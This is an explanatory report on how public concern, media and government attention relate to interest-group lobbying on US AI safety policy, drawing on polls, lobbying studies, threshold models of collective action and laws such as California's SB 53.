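# Public attention and organised participation in AI safety policy debates

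## What do attention, salience and organised participation mean in debates on AI safety?

AI safety policy covers the laws, regulations and official programmes intended to prevent severe harm from the most advanced artificial intelligence systems. These harms include help with making biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape their operators' control. Most proposals apply to frontier developers, the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose models. Unions, universities, charities, trade associations and campaign groups also try to shape the rules.

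A few policy issues attract lobbying from many organisations, which political scientists call a policy bandwagon, while most attract almost none. For AI safety, this raises two questions: whether public attention to the risks of AI brings organisations into policymaking, and whether those organisations raise attention in turn. If both happen, they create a feedback loop in which a modest rise in attention could grow well beyond whatever set it off. If only the first happens, organisations are mostly following the news. The relevant records are largely American and need careful interpretation, because "attention" can mean at least four things that often rise and fall separately.

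### Concern and salience

Concern is how worried people say they are about something. Public salience is how important they think it is compared with other issues, so someone can be very worried about AI and still vote based mainly on grocery prices.

Two American polls from October 2026 show the gap between concern about AI and its salience as a voting issue. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% of US adults said AI is developing too fast and about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. It ranked eleventh of 16 issues, one point behind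 gun policy and 40 points behind the economy.

These were different people answering different questions, so some of the gap could come from method. An older survey does not have that weakness, because the polling company Morning Consult asked the same 2,203 adults both kinds of question in October 2023. Axios published the results in *Poll* (2023). Of those adults, 69% were concerned about the development of AI, but only 27% called regulating it a top priority, which ranked it eleventh of 15. Another 33% called it important but a lower priority, so low salience here does not mean indifference.

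*On the Salience of Political Issues* (Wlezien, 2003) helps explain why people who worry about an issue may still rank it low. It separates an issue's importance from how far it is a problem. Importance is the weight, b, that a person gives the issue when judging politicians. How far it is a problem depends on the distance the person sees between what they want, S, and what they are getting, Q. An "important problem" is the product of the two, in the simplest case b × |S − Q|, and a person's most important problem is the issue that scores highest.

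Suppose a voter gives the economy a weight of 0.5 and AI a weight of 0.1, with the rest spread over other issues. She thinks the economy is 4 points away from where it should be and AI is 8 points away. Multiplying weight by distance gives the economy a score of 2 and AI a score of 0.8. She will tell a pollster that the economy is the most important problem, even though she thinks AI is twice as far from where it should be.

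AI can therefore rise or fall in such rankings without anybody changing their mind about AI. Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain their research, notes that an economic crisis or pandemic can take immigration off voters' minds for a while, even if nothing has been done to ease their worries about it. Similarly, if AI jumped in the rankings during a year of stable prices, the reason might be that people were less worried about inflation, not more worried about AI.

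Measures of salience are unreliable. For decades researchers have asked people to name the most important problem facing the country, a question that, as Wlezien describes, mixes how important an issue is with how much of a problem it is. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that replacing "problem" with "issue" produced very similar answers, and concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive". Other changes in wording can matter a great deal. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, found that a new version of the question showed more concern about global warming and the environment than the old one. The old version is about problems facing the country "today". Much of the harm that AI safety policy addresses has not happened yet, so low figures for AI on that question are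 probably underestimates.

### Media attention and government attention

Media attention is how much news coverage an issue gets. Government attention is how much official activity it gets, such as hearings, bills and requests for comment. Newsrooms and legislatures produce these two, whereas concern and salience are states of mind. Scholars do not always keep the terms separate. *Political Ideology and Issue Importance* describes one use of "salience" for attention from important political actors and another for importance to individuals. Using "salience" only for individuals and "attention" for the press and government avoids most of the confusion.

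Any of the four can occur with or without the others. According to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld, AI entered the American national conversation in late 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT and rivals rushed out their own products. Much coverage of this kind is about products and share prices, and a reader could follow it for months without encountering an argument about catastrophic risk.

Government attention is scarcer than news coverage. In *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, a Brookings Institution review, Signé (2026) lists limited capacity, competing demands, urgent requests, disagreement and outside shocks as factors that keep issues off the agenda. Even so, officials can be busy with an issue that few voters rank first. Legislators introduced over 1,000 AI-related bills in the first four months of 2025, most of them in the states, according to R Street Institute's *AI Policy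 in Congress Mid-2025* (2025).

Public attention may also influence officials on some aspects of an issue but not others. Signé describes research by Schiff (2024) on social media and Congress, which found that public attention to AI led lawmakers' attention when people discussed its economics, but not when they discussed its ethics. Lawmakers still gave more attention to ethics over the same period.

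A count of official activity also doesn't show whether officials want more regulation or less. It would give equal weight to two Senate hearings that R Street contrasts. At the first, on 16 May 2023, senators and witnesses discussed licensing and auditing AI systems, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to regulate. The second, on 8 May 2025, was titled "Winning the AI Race", and its chair, Senator Ted Cruz, wanted to remove restraints on the industry. Altman, again a witness, said that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". R Street argues for light regulation, and its description of the 2023 mood as fear-based reflects that, but Altman's change of position is clear.

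### Organised interests and how they take part

An organised interest, in the broad sense, is any organisation that tries to influence policy. *Defining and classifying interest groups* (Baroni, Carroll and colleagues, 2014) contrasts this definition, which is based on what an organisation does, with a narrower one that covers only associations with members. In the paper's data on more than 900 organisations and other actors involved in European Union proposals, individual firms were the largest category under the broad definition, at 36%. A strict membership rule would exclude all of these firms. In AI policy, it would exclude OpenAI, Anthropic and every university, which would distort the picture of the debate.

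As Baroni and colleagues also point out, the broad definition makes it hard to say how much political activity turns a company or a hospital into an interest group. Counting recorded acts is a rough way around this problem. An organisation participates when it leaves a trace in the policy record, the documents that policymaking produces. In the United States there are five main kinds of trace.

- Lobbying is direct contact with officials to influence a decision. Federal law requires lobbyists to register if they spend more than 20% of their time on it for a client, as UCF Pressbooks' *Interest Groups and Lobbying* explains.
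- Comments are written views sent to an agency, often in answer to a request for information, which is a published invitation to write in on a set of questions.
- Testimony is evidence that a witness gives to a legislative committee, normally by invitation, so it reflects the committee's choices as well as the witness's.
- Positions on bills are declarations of support or opposition that an organisation files with a legislature.
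- Election spending includes gifts to candidates and money for super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them.

One such record covers California's SB 53, a 2025 bill on the safety of frontier models. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists more than 50 supporters, including Anthropic, the University of California, a district council of iron workers and Mothers Against Media Addiction. Five business groups opposed the bill, and four more bodies opposed it "unless amended", which California records as a separate category.

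The list also shows that such counts are inexact. Three of the supporting entries begin with the name Encode, and the committee's staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments. Other acts go unrecorded, such as a phone call from an executive whose few hours a month on politics fall under the 20% threshold.

### Where AI safety policy stops

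*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must result from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be a crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

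AI safety policy is somewhat wider than this statute but is still a small part of AI policy. It includes proposals for licences, outside audits, government testing of models and limits on development, if they aim to prevent severe harm from advanced systems.

Legislators working on AI mostly deal with topics other than safety, though three states have frontier safety laws. The largest topic among state AI bills in 2025, at 20%, was government's own use of AI, according to AEI's *More Than 1000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*. The data come from a student-led project at the University of Florida, and the university's *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* also counts 91 bills on labelling and transparency, a theme that includes marking images or text as AI-generated. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* lists frontier models alongside chatbots, automated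 decisions and pricing algorithms, each the subject of bills in at least a dozen states. In 2026, lawmakers in 34 states introduced close to 100 bills on chatbots, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*.

Related AI policy debates have their own issues and regular participants. Copyright disputes are about who gets paid when a company trains a model on books or music. Disputes over data centres concern electricity bills, water and land. Procurement rules govern what public agencies buy, and bias rules deal with unfair treatment by software in hiring or lending. A publisher may lobby hard on training data and have no view on whether a model could escape its developer's control. Using total AI lobbying to measure interest in AI safety would therefore greatly overstate that interest.

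Public opinion contains the same mixture. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press about its October poll, said his first worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up *Terminator*. Data centres may be the clearest case. 61% of registered voters told Pew that they dislike political leaders who support building them nearby. Such anger can increase news coverage of AI without adding supporters for rules on frontier models.

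Some disputes involve both AI safety and other AI issues. The main one is over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that Republicans in Congress proposed in 2025 threatened both frontier safety bills and laws against algorithmic discrimination, and an organisation could join the dispute because of either. President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws was more selective, naming child safety and data centre infrastructure among the areas that the federal government should leave to the states. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) suggests that this helped to shift state lawmaking towards those subjects.

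### Landmarks, 2022 to 2026

- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 16 May 2023: Sam Altman urges a Senate Judiciary panel to regulate AI.
- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53.
- January 2025: President Trump returns to office and repeals President Biden's executive order on AI.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, the first frontier AI safety law in the country according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).
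- 19 December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, a similar law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 after the amendments that *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) sets out.
- July 2026: Illinois enacts SB 315, which adds mandatory outside audits from 2028.
- 3 November 2026: Americans vote in midterm elections, after campaign groups on both sides of the AI debate have spent money on the races.

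## Why do organisations crowd onto some policy issues and ignore others?

Political scientists long disagreed about whether ordinary lobbying consists of crowded public fights or quiet requests that nobody opposes. Baumgartner and Leech (2001), in *Interest Niches and Policy Bandwagons*, attributed much of the disagreement to how researchers chose their issues. One team took 80 national issues from the political press and found interest groups in conflict on all of them. Another researcher, who studied agricultural groups, found that 92% of his 402 issues affected only a single commodity, product or stage of production. Issues that make the news are unusual, so a sample taken from the news leaves out the quiet ones. Anyone who judged AI policy by California's SB 1047 or the proposed moratorium on state laws would miss the quiet issues too.

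### How unevenly lobbying falls

American law requires organisations that lobby the federal government to report which issues they worked on. Baumgartner and Leech collected the 19,692 reports for the filing period that ended in December 1996, drew a random sample of 137 issues, and counted the organisations active on each.

The median issue in the sample drew lobbying from 15 organisations. Eight issues drew more than 300 each, and the largest, a catch-all spending bill, drew 1,788. The top 5% of issues accounted for more than 45% of all lobbying, while the bottom half accounted for less than 3%. Only one organisation lobbied on each of 23 issues. A few of these served private interests, such as getting permission for a client to do business in China, but 16 were of wider interest, including how to handle caesium waste. Baumgartner and Leech called the crowded issues policy bandwagons and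 the nearly empty ones interest niches.

Real lobbying is probably even more lopsided than this. The sampling method was more likely to select heavily lobbied issues, so the typical issue in Washington likely had fewer than 15 organisations lobbying on it. The reports also omit a good deal, because in 1996 an organisation that spent less than $20,500 on lobbying in six months did not have to register, and nobody had to report advertising, public campaigns, lawsuits, testimony or written comments. Small campaign groups rely on those methods, although Baumgartner and Leech point out that businesses use them too.

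By this measure, California's SB 53 was a crowded issue, with more than 50 supporters and nine opponents on the committee's list. Only 37 of the 137 federal issues involved more than 50 organisations. The comparison is rough, because adding a name to a list of supporters costs far less than paying a lobbyist.

### Who joins as the crowd grows

The mix of organisations differs somewhat between crowded and quiet issues. The table gives Baumgartner and Leech's figures as percentages of the participants on issues of each size, counting an organisation once for every issue it lobbied on.

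| Type of organisation | 1–2 organisations | 3–10 | 11–50 | More than 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 49 | 38 | 39 | 43 |
| Trade associations | 12 | 16 | 20 | 16 |
| Governments | 24 | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| Professional associations | 7 | 13 | 12 | 6 |
| Institutions such as universities and hospitals | 2 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Nonprofits and citizen groups | 2 | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Unions | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
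| *Number of issues* | 32 | 31 | 37 | 37 |
| *Number of participants* | 41 | 178 | 880 | 9,087 |

On issues where only one or two organisations lobbied, nonprofits and citizen groups made up 2% of participants (one group out of 41). Their share was 11% on issues with three to ten organisations, and no higher on issues with more. Nearly all the gain in variety therefore comes when an issue goes from one or two lobbying organisations to a handful.

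In absolute numbers, nonprofits are better represented on crowded issues. An issue with three to ten organisations had about two businesses and less than one nonprofit on average, while an issue with more than 50 had about 106 businesses and 22 nonprofits. If what matters is whether anyone raises an objection, 22 nonprofits are much better than none. If legislators respond to the amount of lobbying, nonprofits are no better off on crowded issues, and the spending figures suggest they may be worse off. Organisations with their own lobbyists reported spending $823 million in 1996. Businesses, trade associations and professional associations accounted for 85% of it, and nonprofits and citizen groups for 9%.

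These figures compare different issues at one moment, so they cannot establish that a crowd brings nonprofits in. Nonprofits may instead help draw the crowd. Baumgartner and Leech, following the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, suspect that unions and citizen groups sometimes start the conflict that attracts hundreds of organisations to an issue.

### Why most organisations stay away

In 1965, the economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation for the shortage of citizen groups. Suppose a safety rule would be worth $20 to each of a million people, and a campaign to win it would cost $500,000. Together they stand to gain $20 million. But each person gets the $20 whether or not they contribute, and no single contribution will decide the result, so each has a reason to let others pay. If everyone reasons this way, nobody campaigns. Economists call this a collective action problem.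 If the same rule would cost one company $2 million, that company has good reason to pay for the whole opposing campaign itself.

Businesses have a second advantage, which Olson described in his by-product theory. A company or trade association already has staff, income and an office for some other purpose, so it can add lobbying to its existing work. A group that only provides a benefit everyone shares must first persuade people to fund it.

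Olson's theory would lead one to expect very few advocates of strict AI safety laws, because a lower chance of catastrophe benefits nearly everyone a little, while the cost of complying falls on a few rich companies. Where such advocates do exist, someone else is probably funding them, most likely foundations and wealthy donors. Scholars worry that large donors then shape what a group works on, as Halpin, Fraussen and Nownes (2017) report in *The balancing act of establishing a policy agenda*.

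*Congressional and Presidential Effects on the Demand for Lobbying* (Baumgartner, Larsen-Price and colleagues, 2011) describes a second collective action problem, which every established, funded group faces each time it considers an issue. Members of Congress introduce more than 8,000 bills in each two-year term and pass about 400. Most of the others are ignored rather than defeated, so it makes sense for a group to wait for a sign that other people will take an issue up.

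Choosing an issue also means dropping others. A lobbyist for a large American union told Baumgartner and Leech's research team that half of the union's lobbying staff had worked for more than a year on a single question, trade relations with China, although hundreds of other issues concerned the union in principle. Businesses also have to join the big issues that others are working on, but they are more often able to keep up their work on niche issues. This helps to explain why they so often lobby alone.

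### How one decision to join leads to another

The large bandwagons are easy to explain by what researchers call size and scope. Bills that spend more money, affect more people or change more law give more organisations a reason to lobby. A defence bill matters to contractors in every state, which is enough to explain why more than 500 organisations lobbied on one in 1996.

Baumgartner and Leech accept that size and scope matter but think they leave too much unexplained. Their best evidence comes from another team's study of lobbying over judicial nominations. Among five Supreme Court nominees, the number of groups involved ranged from 39 for Anthony Kennedy to 145 for Robert Bork, though both were nominated to the same office. This comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't hold the stakes constant, because a nominee whom groups expect to shift the Court's direction is a bigger issue than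 one who would leave it unchanged.

Another proposed explanation is an attention cascade, in which each organisation reacts to those that moved before it. Lobbyists spend much of their time watching one another. If they think an issue won't advance, they stay away, and their absence keeps it from advancing. Once enough organisations are visibly working on it, others conclude that policy may really change. Supporters then join to help it along and opponents join to stop it, which makes the issue look even more active. As a result, two issues of similar importance could attract very different numbers of organisations.

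Two decades earlier, the sociologist Mark Granovetter had modelled such processes in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He gave each person a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. This is the point at which the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. His example was a crowd on the edge of a riot, but he meant the model to cover any yes-or-no choice that depends on what others do, such as whether to strike, vote or adopt a new technology.

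Suppose 100 organisations are deciding whether to lobby on a bill, and each has a threshold, which is the number of others that must be lobbying before it will join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one organisation at each. The organisation with threshold 0 lobbies whatever the others do, so the one with threshold 1 joins. With two now lobbying, the one with threshold 2 joins, and this continues until all 100 are lobbying.

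If the organisation that needed one predecessor needs two instead, the first organisation still registers, but each of the other 99 is waiting for at least two others to register. Lobbying stops at one participant, although the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

Granovetter put the general rule in one line. Let r(t) be the proportion that has joined by round t, and let F(x) be the proportion whose threshold is x or lower. Then

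r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

If 60% have joined by the second round, the proportion in the third is the proportion with thresholds of 60% or less. Growth stops when r, the proportion who have joined, equals F(r), the proportion with thresholds of r or less, because everyone whose threshold has been met is already in. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives a condition for a complete cascade that is easier to check. For every number L smaller than the size of the group, more than L members must have thresholds of L or lower. The altered group fails at L = 1, since only one organisation has a threshold of 0 or 1.

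A reporter would probably misread both outcomes, seeing a broad movement when 100 organisations lobbied and an isolated eccentric when only one did, even though the underlying groups are almost identical. Macy and Evtushenko add a more extreme case. If everyone has a threshold of 1, the whole group is eager to act, but nothing happens because nobody will go first. Low numbers of organisations lobbying on AI safety in a given year would therefore be weak evidence that few cared about it, and a sudden increase would be weak evidence that many had changed their minds.

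It is unclear how well this explains real lobbying, because Granovetter's paper contained no empirical test and the threshold of an actual trade association would be very hard to measure. The mechanism also needs some adjusting. A rioter is safer in a larger crowd because the chance of arrest falls, while a lobbyist joins a crowd because the issue is more likely to move. But the 300th organisation on a bill will struggle to make any difference of its own. It might do better to work on a less crowded issue, or to save its money and leave the work to its allies. These considerations, which Granovetter's rioters do not face, restrain cascades in lobbying.

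The example may be so sensitive partly because its members always follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko changed the model so that members sometimes join before their threshold is met, or drop out after it. With an average error rate of only 3%, most of the unpredictability disappeared, because someone soon joined early and kept the cascade going where it would otherwise have stopped. Such random moves could also start a cascade in groups that had too few people willing to go first. Real organisations have plenty of this randomness, such as when a new director has a favourite subject or a donor takes a sudden interest in an issue. These results leave the cascade idea intact, but make it doubtful that one organisation's threshold decides the whole outcome.

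### Scotland and the European Union

A single year of American lobbying reports could reflect something peculiar to Washington, so a test in a different political system is valuable. Halpin and Baxter (2009), in *The mobilisation of organised interests in policy making*, collected responses to 1,691 public consultations that the government in Scotland ran between 1982 and 2007, by their estimate about 60% of the total. About 18,000 organisations and other actors took part.

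The pattern was again very uneven, in the pooled data and in each parliamentary period. It was also much milder than in Washington:

| Share of participation | United States, 1996 | Scotland, 1982–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Least crowded half of issues | under 3% | about 15% |
| Most crowded 5% of issues | over 45% | about 27% |
| Single largest issue | 17% | 1.5% |

Part of the gap may arise because one sample records consultation responses and the other records lobbying. Answering a consultation costs little, and civil servants often invite responses. In a sample of 173 Scottish consultations, 76% of respondents had received an invitation. Lobbying in Washington is expensive, and the American sample included spending bills that affect almost every organisation in the country. A consultation on AI could therefore attract many responses while very few organisations were paying anyone to lobby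 on it.

The mix of participants differed even more. Governments and public institutions such as schools and health bodies produced over half of the Scottish responses, while individual businesses produced under 8%. Halpin and Baxter attribute some of this to the larger role of the state in British public services. But they found that businesses were over-represented in consultations with few participants, much as in the United States.

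Initial case studies gave reason to doubt that size and scope could explain the crowds. Consultations of the same general type, even those on small regulatory amendments, drew very different numbers of responses. Halpin (2011), in *Explaining Policy Bandwagons*, argued that positive feedback drives the process, with each rise in participation encouraging more. He identified four kinds of actor that help to set off a cascade: keystone groups, whose moves others follow; the media; civil servants; and campaign groups. Since the media and civil servants are not lobbying organisations, a newspaper or an official may have started a run of entries that looks, in the records, like organisations copying one another.

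In the European Union, too, some policy issues attract almost no lobbying. Wonka, De Bruycker and colleagues (2018), in *Patterns of Conflict and Mobilization*, studied 125 legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010, which they grouped into 116 cases. They used news coverage and interviews with officials and lobbyists to identify who had been active. About a third of the cases (38) had almost no lobbying, even though the researchers had deliberately filled most of the sample with proposals that had appeared in at least two news sources. Conflict between interest groups of any kind was low, and businesses and other groups seldom lined up as two opposing blocs.

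None of these studies tracks a cascade as it happens. Final participant counts show that a few issues drew crowds, but the counts could look the same whether organisations imitated one another or the stakes were much higher on those issues. To separate these explanations, researchers need to know who joined when. In *Explaining Policy Bandwagons with Markov Models*, Hug and Jourdain modelled how participation shifted from one stage to the next in five Californian policy processes, following each dispute through agencies, the legislature, the courts and ballot measures. All five were obvious bandwagons, so they can reveal how a crowd builds, but explaining why most issues never draw one would also require following issues that didn't take off.

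### Does government activity bring the lobbyists?

A simpler explanation for why many organisations arrive together is that the government has started to act on the issue. A company with no interest in Washington becomes interested when a committee begins to discuss regulating its product. Political scientists call this the demand effect, because official activity creates demand for lobbying among both opponents and supporters. Official activity can also solve the second collective action problem, because organisations all learn from a hearing at the same time that policy may change.

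Baumgartner and colleagues tested the idea by matching lobbying reports to congressional hearings in 56 policy areas, such as banking, immigration and telecommunications. They first reproduced their research group's earlier analysis of the late 1990s, then extended it to 16 half-year periods from 1996. For each area and period, they asked how many more organisations filed lobbying reports when Congress held more hearings, and they ran the same test for hired lobbying firms. The table shows the estimated extra reports for each additional hearing, with the number of observations in brackets.

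| | Before controlling for past lobbying | After controlling for past lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations, first analysis | 1.67 (224) | 0.25 (42) |
| Organisations, longer analysis | 1.88 (896) | 0.18 (364) |
| Hired firms, first analysis | 2.90 (224) | 1.96 (42) |
| Hired firms, longer analysis | 5.27 (896) | 2.05 (364) |

The first column mostly compares policy areas with one another. Health has many hearings and many lobbyists, while unemployment has few of either. That could reflect demand, or health could just be a bigger subject. Controlling for the amount of lobbying in the previous half-year removes much of this ambiguity, because the earlier figure already reflects anything that stays the same for years, such as the size of an industry. The remaining relationship is between changes in hearings and changes in lobbying.

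For organisations, the estimate then shrinks a great deal, from 1.67 to 0.25 in the first analysis. The lower figure was significant only at the 10% level and rested on 42 observations, because those models also controlled for federal spending and the number of firms in the relevant part of the economy, and missing data on the two removed most of the sample. The longer analysis, which dropped the number of firms, is more convincing. Its estimate of 0.18 is smaller but significant at the 1% level. Twenty extra hearings would be associated with about 38 more organisations according to the first column and fewer than four according to the second. An average policy area had 113 organisations, so the immediate effect is real but small.

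The increase of four organisations is only the immediate effect of a rise in hearings. The number of organisations in one half-year predicts the number in the next almost perfectly, with a coefficient of 0.98, so nearly all of any increase carries over. If the rise in hearings lasted for years, it could add far more than four organisations. A precise estimate would be misleading, because the total depends heavily on whether the coefficient is 0.98 or 0.96.

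Hired firms respond more strongly. The estimate for them stays at about two reports per hearing after the control, or 41 for twenty hearings. This makes sense because an organisation that suddenly appears on a committee's agenda can hire a lobbying firm quickly but takes much longer to set up an office in Washington. A study that counted only in-house lobbyists would miss many newcomers.

Federal spending was more weakly related to how many organisations lobbied in an area. In the longer analysis, before controlling for past lobbying, an extra $100 billion of spending in an area was associated with about five more organisations. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that much lobbying is about rules rather than budgets. AI safety regulation involves little federal spending compared with defence or health, but this evidence suggests that its small budget should not keep lobbyists away.

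The results for the president were less expected. In areas where presidents usually lead, such as defence and foreign relations, more presidential activity went with less reported lobbying. Organisations may have lobbied less, or they may have turned from Congress to the executive branch. The disclosure law covers lobbying of almost everyone who works for Congress but only of senior officials in the executive branch, so some of the redirected lobbying would not have been reported. This is a problem for studying lobbying on AI, where presidents of both parties have acted by executive order. Low reported lobbying after such an order might only mean that organisations were lobbying the executive branch instead.

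### What hearings cannot tell us

Hearings reflect government attention, so the demand effect does not show that public attention draws organisations in. Committees hold hearings to write laws, question agencies or gather information, often on matters that few voters could name. Baumgartner and colleagues had no measure of public opinion, so their findings are equally compatible with a public that pushed Congress to act and one that never noticed.

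The design also cannot rule out influence in the other direction. An industry might persuade a friendly chairman to hold a hearing, and because the hearings and lobbying reports come from the same half-year, that lobbying would appear to be an effect of the hearing. A third event could also cause both. The release of ChatGPT gave senators a reason to hold hearings and companies a reason to hire lobbyists, so hearings and lobbying would have risen together even if senators and companies had ignored each other. Controlling for past lobbying removes slow trends, but not the effect of a shock within the half-year.

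In *Timing is Everything?*, Berkhout, Carroll and colleagues (2011) link the order of lobbying and legislation to older debates about the purpose of lobbying. If organisations and politicians both react to problems in society, lobbying and legislation should rise together. If organisations get the laws they ask for, lobbying should come before legislation. If politicians set the agenda, lobbying should come after. In the harshest version of this last view, politicians threaten an industry with bills so that it will pay for their campaigns. Berkhout and colleagues doubt that this explains lobbying in general, because most American interest organisations make no campaign contributions and European ones have little scope to make them.

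Yearly figures can make all three sequences look the same. If a bill comes in March and a wave of registrations in June, both rise in the same year, just as they would if the order were reversed. More frequent records can separate the sequences. The European Parliament keeps a list of lobbyists with passes to its buildings, and Berkhout and colleagues gathered copies from roughly every two months between 2007 and 2009, covering 6,033 organisations. Even with such detail, there may be no typical order. A rail company might lobby for a new rule, which might then prompt airlines to lobby, so that lobbying comes before legislation in one industry and after it in the other.

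The best evidence on whether government attention increases lobbying or the reverse comes from the American states. Baumgartner and colleagues describe a related study in which congressional hearings were followed by more lobbying in state capitals on the same subjects, even after accounting for the state legislatures' own activity. State lobbying is unlikely to have caused the congressional hearings, though an event of national importance could have prompted both. Congress might therefore stimulate state lobbying on AI without passing any law. Measuring influence in both directions at once requires repeated measurements of attention and participation, and a model that lets each affect the other.

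### Does public opinion bring organisations in?

Only a few studies measure public salience directly. Rasmussen, Carroll and Lowery (2014), in *Representatives of the Public?*, examined 4,501 contributions to 142 online consultations by the European Commission, the body that proposes EU laws. More organisations took part when an issue was in a policy area that the public regarded as salient, and when it had consequences for public spending. The results varied somewhat by issue, but they generally support a link between public salience and participation, which the American work on hearings did not test.

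The measure of salience covers whole policy areas, not particular proposals, so the link is looser than it may sound. The public might rank health as important even if nobody outside the industry had heard of a given consultation on medical devices. A busy consultation in a salient area could therefore reflect public feeling about the specific proposal, or just the many organisations that big policy areas always support. AI safety would be hard to place on such a scale because the public also worries about many other aspects of AI.

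There is also the question of how public opinion would reach an organisation's decisions. Halpin, Fraussen and Nownes reviewed the research on how groups choose their issues and sorted the reasons into five kinds:

- what members, donors and the group's mission call for;
- the money, skills and experience it has;
- whether similar groups are already working on the issue;
- the chance of winning, or the need to block something;
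- how much attention the issue is getting from government, the public and the media.

A survey of national groups in Australia asked about five possible motives for choosing issues, and the answers fitted a model with several distinct motives better than one with a single general motive. Attention from government, the public and the media is one of the five, and it can conflict with the others. A group might ignore an issue at the top of the news because it has no expert on staff or because an ally already covers it. It might also take up an unpopular cause that will probably lose, because the members who fund it care about that cause.

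The third reason on the list can work in either direction. Some groups avoid an issue because their allies are already working on it, which leads to niches. Others join their allies to add their voice or to earn help in return later. Both strategies are reasonable, and counting the lobbyists on an issue shows only which was more common there.

Rising public concern about AI could bring organisations into safety policy because members demand action, donors offer money, or politicians hold hearings and set off the demand effect. Only the last route requires the government to act first. If that is the main route, a surge of public worry that produces no bills or hearings should have little effect on who lobbies.

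### Who stays after the attention fades

Organisations join an issue and stay with it for different reasons. In *Dropping off the bandwagon*, Hamilton (2023) studied civil society organisations that campaigned against the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership, a proposed agreement between the European Union and the United States that became one of the most contested trade agreements in Europe. He used the organisations' positions in Twitter networks to predict which would keep taking part. Salience often had only a short-lived effect on whether an organisation stayed involved. Organisational maintenance, which means keeping an organisation going by retaining members, raising money and paying staff, explained continued campaigning better than the conditions that had first drawn groups in.

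But maintenance also encouraged like-minded opponents of the agreement to split into factions, and groups that had adapted to survive in their own country's politics could find it harder to take part in European debates. These findings come from one campaign, and a Twitter network is an imperfect guide to political work because a group may go quiet online while its staff continue to meet officials. They also cover only civil society organisations, whereas a large company with a permanent lobbying office does not need a popular cause to keep that office open.

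Other records differ widely in how long organisations appear to stay. In Scotland, 57% of the actors in Halpin and Baxter's data responded to a single consultation in 25 years, and only 6% responded to more than ten. In Washington, the number of organisations in each policy area barely changed from one half-year to the next. Part of the difference is that the American figures are totals, which stay the same if 20 organisations leave an area and 20 others enter.

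Berkhout and colleagues distinguish two kinds of participant in lobbying populations. A few organisations are almost permanent participants, often advocacy groups whose main purpose is to influence policy. Most are temporary and lobby only when a policy affects their other business. Berkhout and colleagues suggest that the permanent ones are more likely to lobby before the government acts, and the temporary ones afterwards. If this account holds for AI safety, a surge of attention would bring in many organisations that mainly work on other things, and most would leave once the bill that concerned them had passed or failed. Those still involved in a quiet year would mainly be groups with steady funding for the subject and companies that the rules directly affect.

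## How much does the public care about AI risk, and what changes that?

How much people appear to care about AI depends largely on whether the pollster also mentions other concerns. The table below lists questions about AI alone first, then questions that have people weigh AI against other concerns. The YouGov result comes second-hand from an EIN Presswire press release, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the 2026 U.S. Elections* (2026). The April figures come from Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, and the British ones from Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024). *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes the five-country survey, which covered the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland.

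| Respondents and date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Americans, December 2025 (YouGov) | Whether AI could pose a risk to humanity | 77% concerned |
| 1,001 US registered voters, 17–20 April 2026 (Fox News) | Overall opinion of AI | 54% unfavourable, 43% favourable |
| US adults, October 2026 (AP and NORC) | Keeping AI under human control | About 80% call it extremely or very important |
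| US registered voters, published 8 October 2026 (Pew) | Importance of each of 16 issues to their vote | 44% call AI very important, eleventh of 16 |
| About 10,000 people in five countries, June 2025 (Trippenbach and colleagues) | Most important problems, without prompting | AI ranks below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment |
| British adults, 2024 (Rethink Priorities) | Three likeliest causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, without prompting | 9% name AI |

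Even Pew's 44% probably overstates how much voters care about AI, because they rated each issue separately and could call any number of them very important. The percentages for the 16 issues add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight of them very important.

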